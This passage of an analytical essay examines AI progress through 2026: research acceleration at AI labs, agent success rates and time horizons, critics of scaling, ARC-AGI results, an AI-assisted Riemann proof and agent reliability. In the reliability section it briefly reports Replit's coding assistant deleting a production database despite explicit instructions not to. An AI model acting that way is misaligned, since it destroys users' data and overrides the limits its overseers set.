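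The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's acceleration, according to Naam, who adds that their analysis leaves open how much came from AI. This conflicts with METR's reading less than it seems to, because the training compute METR excluded is only one of the things Anthropic buys. An economist would count money spent on running AI agents for researchers as an input, while METR would count the same agents as AI speeding up research. The two readings differ on whether the agents achieved more than the same money would have if spent on staff and experiments, and there isn't enough public evidence to settle that.

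Naam also points out that much of Anthropic's visible acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. A company that is behind can improve faster than the leaders by adopting methods that others have already shown to work, but it loses this advantage once it catches up.

Anthropic looks exceptional compared with the other companies. OpenAI's 16.4 points a year is only 17% above Epoch's rate for the field. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own index had risen steadily, without speeding up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. It credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview published at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called AI's help in building new AI a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The comparison is rough because each company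 uses its own index and baseline.

The evidence for an earlier acceleration is broader. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch's researchers attributed to reasoning models. The reinforcement learning and longer reasoning that began with o1 explain that part of the speed-up, without AI systems having to contribute to the research.

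### Success rates inside OpenAI

In 2026 OpenAI began to publish how often its agents succeed at the work its own researchers give them. It sorts tasks by the estimated time a person would need, uses an AI agent to classify the outcomes, and leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on four-to-eight-hour tasks from 13% to 35%.

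The average hides very different results for different kinds of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with others relayed by TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian report. Some rows are broad categories and others are single jobs.

| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
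| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Because success rates differ so much between kinds of work, the average can rise without any improvement in the models. If researchers gave agents one monitoring job for every four pieces of serving code, and success rates stayed as they are in the table, the average would be 36%. With equal numbers of each, it would be 52%. OpenAI acknowledges that changes in what researchers delegate may have affected its figures. Its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), recorded notable increases between January and August in technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work at the top of the table. But people also tend to hand over harder tasks as they come to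 trust an agent, which lowers the average. The published figures don't show which effect was larger.

Agents also needed help with long tasks. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both can be true because an agent can finish some three-day tasks and still fail most tasks that take an afternoon.

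### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI, nine at Google

Naam used these data to estimate that agents doing real work succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google, which published a similar chart with Gemini Argon. Converting index scores into METR horizons gives roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam concludes that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening.

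For a rough check, we can plot OpenAI's two headline rates at the middle of their task groups (2.8 hours and 5.7 hours), draw a METR-style curve through the two points, and extend it to shorter tasks.

| Month in 2026 | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| March | about 50 minutes | about 13 minutes |
| October | about 2 hours 15 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The October 80% horizon agrees with Naam's figure and hardly changed in seven months. But the 50% horizon more than doubled, at a rate of one doubling every five months, close to the pace of METR's chart. Naam's claim that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than forecast depends on using the 80% horizon.

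Requests that no model could satisfy may explain why the two horizons behave so differently. Researchers sometimes ask for something ambiguous or impossible, and sometimes the tools break. If this makes 15% of requests fail, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and better models will move the 80% horizon only slightly. Naam raised OpenAI's success rates to allow for such requests, and reports that his conclusions hold under other allowances. The horizon itself, however, is sensitive to the allowance. In the rough check above, assuming that 10% of requests are impossible raises the October figure from 16 minutes to 26, and assuming 20% raises it to 44.

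A larger problem is that METR counts the hours a person new to the task would need, and Naam mentions an estimate that an expert could be as much as ten times faster. If OpenAI's and Google's estimates describe their own experienced staff, a tenfold correction shrinks the gaps from 33-fold and 41-fold to about 3-fold and 4-fold. The nine-hour benchmark figure is also partly a projection, since it is more than twice the longest 80% horizon METR has measured. As Naam argues, anyone who reads METR's chart as hours of their own staff's time greatly overestimates the models, but most of his 33-fold gap could come from comparing newcomers' hours with experts' hours.

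### Checkable and open-ended work

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Ord's point that reinforcement learning mainly improves checkable abilities is one reason to expect this gap, since benchmarks also consist of tasks that are easy to grade.

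In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad-style half of FrontierScience, a set of questions in physics, chemistry and biology, and 25% on its open-ended research tasks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Unleashes FrontierScience for AI-Fueled Scientific Reasoning*. The research tasks may be harder, so we can't attribute the whole 52-point gap to their open-endedness. METR has better evidence because it graded the same work in two ways, and agents did substantially worse when it judged the work as a whole than when it ran automatic tests.

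It is harder to establish whether the gap is growing, because that requires two series of measurements over time, and the existing series give conflicting evidence. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said that Claude's success rate on its hardest, least-specified coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 points in six months. That is very fast progress on messy work, but it covers only coding, and Anthropic judged the results itself. Success rates on OpenAI's research tasks rose more slowly, and those on the kinds of work where models do worst remain below a third.

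Controlled trials with real users avoid the grading problem. In 2025, METR timed software developers working with and without AI tools. The developers believed the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they were 19% slower. METR's follow-up estimated a speed-up of about 20%, according to a New York Times feature of April 2026 reprinted in The Indian Express. Over the same period, horizons on METR's chart had grown several-fold. The tools had gone from slowing developers down to helping them modestly, which is a real improvement but far smaller than the chart alone would suggest.

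No test measures how well a model chooses which research ideas to pursue, so the evidence is limited to what researchers say. OpenAI's staff said people came up with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, pretraining researchers described working out some ideas with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one said it had supplied important ones. Another still trusted their own judgment about which ideas to pursue but had no confidence that this would last.

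## The argument that neural networks lack something fundamental

Many critics of scaling accept that some of the improvement in models is real, but they think neural networks of the current kind lack something people have, so that no amount of progress on familiar tasks will add up to general intelligence. Their argument has four steps.

1. Neural networks learn regularities of their training data.
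2. General ability, which lets a person cope with an unfamiliar task, needs more than that.
3. More parameters, data and compute give a network more regularities but not the missing thing.
4. The gains from scaling are therefore real, but they mask the lack of a basic advance.

Falling loss and longer time horizons don't refute the argument, because a network that lacks something fundamental could still keep improving at everything that resembles its training data.

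Almost everyone agrees that neural networks learn regularities, but people disagree about whether some of those regularities are general methods. A network trained on addition could store the sums it has seen and fail on new ones, or it could learn to add digit by digit and carry, which also works on new sums. Both are regularities of the same data. If training on enough varied problems produces methods for tackling new problems, then scaling does supply general ability.

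### What each critic thinks is missing

Gary Marcus thinks networks lack abstract rules that hold for any value, including values outside the training examples. In one of his experiments from the 1990s, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which all end in 0. A person would conclude that the task is to repeat the input, but the network learned that the last digit is always 0, so it tended to turn 1111 into 1110.

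In February 2025, Marcus (2025) argued in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI. His main example was Grok 3, which xAI trained with 15 times the compute of Grok 2 but which still made mistakes in basic mathematics and spelling. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had begun to write its own symbolic descriptions of unfamiliar games. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called this a vindication of his long campaign for symbolic world models, but wrote that the key unknown was how robust the ability is.

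François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, cares more about how efficiently a system learns new skills than about what it can already do. A program can master chess through millions of practice games and still be unable to learn draughts from a page of rules. His ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award and left Meta to build the start-up AMI, argues that intelligence depends on predicting how the physical world will change, including in response to one's own actions. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he regards large language models as a dead end. In a late November 2026 interview relayed by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*), he supported this view by comparing the data that models and children take in. Large models train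 on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of text at about three bytes each, which he rounds to 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in roughly the same amount. He concluded that text alone will never produce human-level AI.

Bytes are a poor measure of what anyone can learn, though. One moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, so most of the child's 100 terabytes is repetition, and people blind from birth develop full human intelligence without any visual data. The calculation also counts only the text that models train on, while the leading models train on images too.

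A 2024 experiment gives LeCun better support. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese overview of world-model research, describes how researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi rides. The model gave sensible routes until the researchers introduced detours. Keyon Vafa, who led the study, said that closing 1% of the streets cut its accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. The model had learned to give directions without learning an accurate map of the city. It was small and trained on nothing else, so the result shows that good predictions can coexist with a poor picture of the world, but not that they always do.

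Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, wants systems that keep learning from their own experience. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen in the world, and that they have no goal against which to judge their actions. A deployed model can adjust to a mistake within a conversation, but the correction does not carry over to the next one because the model's weights stay fixed.

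Ilya Sutskever's account is the least specific and the closest to the four steps above. His 2024 remark to Reuters was about pretraining, but in November 2025 he told Patel that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best with another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. He thought the second student was likely to have the better career, and that today's models are more like the first. Days later he added on X that scaling the current approach would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that something important would still be missing.

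The agreement among these five eminent critics is weaker evidence than it seems, because they differ on what neural networks lack. Marcus wants rules and built-in structure. Sutton's best-known essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), argues that building human knowledge into AI systems loses in the long run to general methods that exploit more compute. Sutton puts trial and reward at the centre of intelligence, while LeCun gives them a minor role. Even within LeCun's camp, the missing element is hard to define. 蒋 quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell as saying that "world model" has come to stand for everything current AI lacks, and that researchers don't know what such a model must contain or whether it would bring general intelligence.

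### ARC-AGI, from the first version to the third

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure the ability he thinks networks lack. In the original format, a task shows two to six pairs of small coloured grids, each with an input and its transformed output. The solver has to work out the rule, such as completing a pattern or letting objects fall, and apply it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule, so memorised answers don't help.

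| Test | What the solver does | Earlier score | Recent top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infers a rule from example grids | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | The same, with harder rules | 24% (contest winner, November 2025) | 91.25% (contest winner, December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Plays games without instructions | below 1% (all models, March 2026) | 81.2% in the standard set-up (Claude Fable 5.2), 100% with the provider's own settings (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

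The 24% comes from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and the December 2026 results come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The contest winner, Yi-Chia Chen, used open-source AI without internet access, according to the winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), so the jump on ARC-AGI-2 didn't come only from the largest companies.

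In ARC-AGI-3 the player must discover what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to get there, yet the scoring penalises trial and error heavily. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score is calculated by dividing the number of actions a good first-time human player needed by the number the AI needed, then squaring the result. If the person takes 10 actions and the model takes 20, the model scores 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, read that model's 7.8% as winning fewer than one game in ten. But a model that finished every level with three times the human number of actions would score only 11%, so early scores could understate what models could finish.

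Even so, scores rose very fast. In May 2026 the foundation examined 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%, and traced the failures to three systematic patterns of error, as The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported. In July GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with OpenAI's own settings. With those settings, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation's staff had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than models even after models learned to finish the games.

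The two set-ups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write and loses its reasoning after each action. OpenAI's settings preserve the reasoning between actions and condense it when it grows too long. GPT-5.6 Sol had already gone from 7.8% to 38.3% with such settings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Chollet responded by ruling out software written for the benchmark and allowing general-purpose settings that any customer can use. He had good reason to be strict, since Claude Opus 4.6, using hand-made software, scored 97.1% on a game the software's makers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

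Memory seems to have been the main obstacle for GPT-6 Astra. With OpenAI's settings, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% however much it was allowed to reason, while in the standard set-up its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. Astra's weights were fixed while it played, yet it learned the rules of each game from the results of its own actions. A network with fixed weights can evidently learn from experience during a session, though Sutton is right that this learning disappears when the session ends.

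Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the model's ARC-AGI-3 result with its result on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 was statistically tied with two other models and improved far less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but scored below its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Critics would predict this pattern from a system that had learned a genre of puzzle. Such practice matters under Chollet's definition because a model that has practised thousands of similar games has more relevant experience than a first-time player, and counting actions doesn't reveal the difference.

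A system can score well on the first version of the ARC test without having general ability. Researchers at the technology company Cognizant trained a network with 75 million parameters from scratch on ARC puzzles, and it can do nothing except grid puzzles. Training it and generating its answers took just over four hours on one processor. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports that it scored about 76% on the first version and about 17% on the second. The first score also shows that a design suited to the problem can replace a great deal of scale.

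ARC-AGI results are nonetheless strong evidence against the claim that neural networks can't learn new rules from a few examples, but much weaker evidence that scaling produced this ability. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has explained what produced its gains, and Marcus complains, with some justification, that outsiders don't know how Astra works. The foundation also points out that its games are deterministic and closed-ended, unlike most real-world situations.

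### *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made harder step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Solving it takes 2^n − 1 moves for n discs, so seven discs need 127 moves and ten need 1,023.

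Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy puzzles, but reasoning models were ahead at medium difficulty. Beyond a certain puzzle size, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero, and the reasoning models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles got harder. Giving a model the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi barely increased the size at which it failed. Many readers took this as proof that the models were matching patterns and only appeared to reason.

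Alex Lawsen quickly published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with Claude Opus listed as co-author. Lawsen objected that listing every move for a large tower could exceed the models' output limits, and that models did well when asked for a program that generates the moves. He also pointed out that in another puzzle, River Crossing, the Apple team had marked models wrong for failing to solve versions with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat that holds three, which have no solution. Lawsen later said that the reply had begun as a joke and contained errors, but the point about River Crossing was correct.

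A replication that summer, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, partly supported both sides. On solvable versions of River Crossing, models handled more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi they still struggled at around eight discs, even when the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time, so output limits were not the whole explanation.

A small, constant rate of error would produce much the same collapse. If a model gets 99.9% of its moves right, and a single wrong move ruins the solution, it completes seven discs 88% of the time, ten discs 36% of the time and twelve discs 2% of the time, even though its reasoning is the same at every size. Marcus would argue that a system that truly possessed a rule would apply it without slips, as a conventional program does. But people who know the rule also make slips over a thousand moves, so slips alone can't prove that a system lacks the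 rule, although a system that makes them can't be trusted to carry out long procedures unaided.

Later models have tended to work around the problem in the way Lawsen described. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run code, the model wrote a program for each game. For one maze with guards, it wrote separate solvers for navigation, combat and moving patrols.

### The Riemann hypothesis

If networks can only recombine what they have seen, they should be unable to solve a problem that needs new ideas. The Riemann hypothesis seemed to be such a problem. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann suggested that, apart from some trivial exceptions, every input at which the function equals zero is a complex number with a real part of exactly 1/2. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, told Patel in March 2026 that mathematicians prized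 the problem partly because they were fairly sure a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas (quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers the next day. In October, OpenAI had proved a weaker statement called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. In Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (2026), Jonathan Keating of Oxford says he had never expected to see that result in his lifetime, and calls the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking". Aaronson (2026) compares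 the results in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, whose title mocks the dismissal of language models as "stochastic parrots". AI had previously shown that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie at most 3/8 from the line where Riemann placed them, compared with a trivial bound of 1/2. The new proof shows that they all lie on the line.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by Mowshowitz, reproduces Alpöge's account of how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge says he planned to combine two quite different ideas that appeared in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there Claude took over. For example, Claude proposed chaining together a very large number of steps of one kind, about the square root of the length of the sum under study. This was meant to imitate a device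 that works in a related problem but has no obvious counterpart among the whole numbers. Alpöge says there were tens of such moments.

Two days after the announcement, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result amazing but denied that it showed general ability. He stressed that a brilliant mathematician had guided the process for months, and he doubted that AI could have done it alone. By Alpöge's account, Marcus is right about the guidance, but Claude made the decisive moves in the last stretch. That is evidence against the claim that the network lacks something fundamental, because such a lack should show up in the network's own contribution.

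Marcus also complained that the proof ran to 250,000 pages and that nobody had yet reported new concepts in it. The length was a temporary problem, since Anthropic used Claude to cut the Lean version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 within days, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*. It is harder to judge whether the proof contains new concepts until mathematicians have digested it. Alpöge describes some of the ideas as new. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University objected that the proof doesn't answer "why?", while the Fields medallist James Maynard thought that, once understood, it could rank among the greatest results in mathematics. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects both reactions.

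Other results from the same month weaken the objection about concepts. OpenAI and Anthropic each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, and OpenAI determined the exact exponent of matrix multiplication, a problem open since 1969. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) notes that several of the new results rest on a shared framework from the geometry of tensors. The AI systems therefore seem to have built tools that apply to more than one problem, as mathematicians do when they open up a field.

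Marcus's strongest point is that the success depended on resources other fields lack. Claude could rely on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had already written in checkable form. Medicine, business and robotics have nothing similar. He compared the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, a feat of brute force that didn't generalise. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes software and prose.

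Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32, but they used a technique that Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and its rank is the number of independent solutions in whole numbers or fractions needed to generate all the others, apart from a finite number of exceptions. Quanta Magazine's account, *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, treats the reliance on an existing technique as a sign of what AI still can't do.

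The result is a mixed sign. In three months, AI made the known method far more productive, whereas people working with the same technique had needed 18 years to raise the record from 28 to 29. But it didn't replace the method, and whether ranks have an upper limit is still open. AI produced ideas that surprised experts when it had to find a proof and had a checker to verify it, but here it used an existing method to search harder for a new record. A better search may have been the quickest way to that record, so the case can't show that AI was incapable of anything else.

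### Moving barriers and overbroad victories

Critics often point to a new limitation after AI overcomes an old one. In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. Within about a year, ChatGPT was answering such questions correctly. On 22 November 2026, when Elon Musk responded to the Riemann proof by declaring that superintelligence had arrived, LeCun replied that no car could drive itself anywhere in all conditions, which a 17-year-old learns to do in 20 hours of practice, and that no robot could match an untrained 8-year-old. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) records the replies to LeCun, including that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training and that driverless cars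 already carry passengers.

When an old barrier falls, a critic can fairly point to a new one if they named it beforehand or if the success left it untouched. Marcus's response to the Riemann proof passes this test. In February 2025 he had written that reasoning models did well at mathematics and code because developers could generate large amounts of verified data in those fields, and that this was unlikely to work in the open-ended world. At the end of 2024 he also made a bet with Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, about ten tasks that AI might manage by the end of 2027. In September 2026 Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of them. One of the tasks is to turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check, and after this autumn it looks as if AI might manage that one.

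Chollet's foundation is a less clear case. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so its refusal to call Astra AGI was consistent. But its next test, due in early 2027, will target what it calls the "invention gap", using tasks that need new ideas. Coming up with new ideas is a different ability from learning a new skill efficiently. If a model passes that test too, Chollet's original account of what models lack will have little left to explain.

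LeCun's current argument holds up better than his old example because the physical tasks he names remain unsolved. It is also a narrower claim, since a system could lack an 8-year-old's dexterity and still do most paid intellectual work.

Defenders of scaling make the opposite mistake when they treat success on checkable problems as proof of general ability. Mathematics suits current methods unusually well because a computer can check every attempt, both in training and in use. A model's ability on such problems can far exceed its other abilities. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as solving extremely hard problems but struggling to work out what its user wanted. Understanding AI raises the possibility of a future in which AI solves the toughest problems in mathematics but can't plan a wedding.

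Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about the dangers of advanced AI, drew a more careful conclusion than Musk. He expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", and he includes much of AI research in that category. If he is right, today's networks could lack something fundamental, as the critics argue, and still help researchers find it. Whether they can help depends on how much of the search consists of tests with clear results, such as whether a new design trains faster, and how much consists of choosing which ideas to test.

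### What researchers believe about scaling

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed researchers for a report on the future of the field, published in March 2025. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI. In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues published *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a survey of 480 people who work on language processing. Only 17% agreed that scaled-up versions of existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in their field this century, while respondents had guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree.

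Both surveys predate the results of 2026, and neither shows whether the majority was right. Researchers in 2022 were sceptical of an approach that solved many of their field's standard problems within a few years, which is a reason to discount the 2025 majority somewhat. The 2025 question was also about AGI, a harder goal, and it left "current approaches" undefined. A respondent who counted reinforcement learning and long reasoning as new ideas could have answered "unlikely" and still expected nearly everything that has happened since.

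## Reliability and whether it improves with scale

A system with every ability the critics ask for would still be hard to use if nobody knew when it would fail. Average accuracy is the share of tasks a system gets right, while reliability depends on whether it fails on the same tasks each time, whether people can predict the failures, and how much damage they do.

Suppose agents A and B each process 80 of a company's 100 invoices correctly. A always succeeds on the 80 invoices in dollars and always fails on the 20 in foreign currencies, so the company can send the foreign ones to a clerk and let A handle the rest. B has an 80% chance of success on every invoice. If the company ran the batch five times, A would get the same 80 invoices right every time, while B would get only about 33 right in all five runs. Nobody can tell in advance where B will fail, so a clerk has to check all of B's invoices.

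### Four parts of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) borrowed their account of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* divides it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

A consistent system gets the same result when it repeats a task under the same conditions. New York City's chatbot for businesses was inconsistent in 2024, when ten journalists asked it the same question and got different wrong answers.

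A robust system keeps working when something changes that shouldn't matter. If an agent can help a customer who asks to cancel a subscription, it should also help one who asks to end a plan. It should cope when a website times out or a database returns its columns in a new order.

A predictable system signals when it is likely to be wrong. Its confidence should be calibrated, so that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The system should also discriminate, giving higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones. A model that is right on 70% of questions and reports 70% confidence on all of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which answers to check.

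Safety, in this narrow sense, means that failures do limited harm. Two file-management agents could each succeed 80% of the time, but one might put files in the wrong folder when it fails and the other might delete them. In July 2025 Replit's AI coding assistant deleted a production database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes.

### How errors add up over long tasks

The slips that could explain the models' collapse on the Tower of Hanoi add up in the same way on any long task. If an agent gets each of N steps right with probability p and can't undo a mistake, it completes the task with probability p^N. Setting p^H equal to a chosen success rate s gives the longest task, H steps, that the agent completes at that rate:

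H = ln s / ln p

| Success per step | Success on a 100-step task | Longest task at 50% success | Longest task at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 6 steps | 2 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 68 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 692 steps | 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

Each tenfold cut in a model's error rate per step makes the longest task it can finish about ten times longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relation to argue that small gains on short tests can hide rapid growth in the length of task a model can finish. For example, an improvement from 99% to 99.9% accuracy on single steps adds less than one point to the score, but it is a tenfold cut in errors.

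Repairing a mistake before it does harm helps an agent as much as not making it. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but repairs half of its mistakes in time, it completes 61% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%. If it repairs nine out of ten, it completes 90%, the same as an agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models long runs using the rates at which an agent makes errors, recovers from them and fails the task because of them, and finds that long-run success depends mainly on recovery. But in one dataset of 2,518 recorded runs, agents often failed to recover from their first mistake and rarely caught their own errors.

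The formula also assumes that the risk of error is the same at every step, regardless of the task or what happened earlier. Suppose an agent makes no errors on 90% of tasks and fails one step in ten on the rest. Its average error rate is still 1% per step, but it completes 90% of 100-step tasks because its errors are concentrated in the other 10%.

Measurements also show that models succeed on long tasks more often than they would if their errors were independent. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests agents on chains of dependent requests to software services. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the links when it did them separately. With independent errors, it would complete 35% of chains of 20, but it completed 72.7%. Part of the gap may come from the grading, which checks only the final result and the earlier steps that later ones depend on. METR's time horizons show a similar pattern. Independent errors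 would make a model's 50% horizon about three times its 80% horizon, but for Claude Opus 4.5 the ratio was nearly eleven.

Errors can also make further errors more likely within a run. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, concludes that runs tend either to go well or to derail badly. Agents therefore finish more long tasks than the simple formula predicts. The survey also concludes that researchers can't yet reliably predict what triggers the derailment.

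### Reliability across model generations

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing and several steps of reasoning, and τ-bench, in which an agent handles an airline's customer service. They kept 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made some tool calls fail, changed data formats, and asked the agents how confident they were in their results.

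Over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors.

The table gives τ-bench scores from Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024. All scores except accuracy run from 0 to 1, and a discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

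| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Same outcome on repeated runs | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Share of tasks without a rule violation | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Overall reliability (excludes safety) | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

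Whether reliability lags accuracy depends partly on how the two are compared. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, accuracy rose by 19 points and reliability by only 0.08, but reliability started closer to its maximum. GPT-5.5 removed about 48% of the remaining errors and about 40% of the remaining shortfall in reliability, so the two improved at similar rates on this benchmark.

The consistency measure also favours weak models. For each task, the Princeton group calculates (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A model that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, while a model that succeeds half the time scores 0. As a model improves from always failing a task to always succeeding, its consistency score therefore falls before it rises. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate model (12.9%) and the most accurate one (79.2%) have the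 same outcome consistency, 0.84. Another model answered only 25.7% of the questions correctly but scored 0.82 for overall reliability. GPT-5.5 scored lower, at 0.79, with an accuracy of 62.8%, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model.

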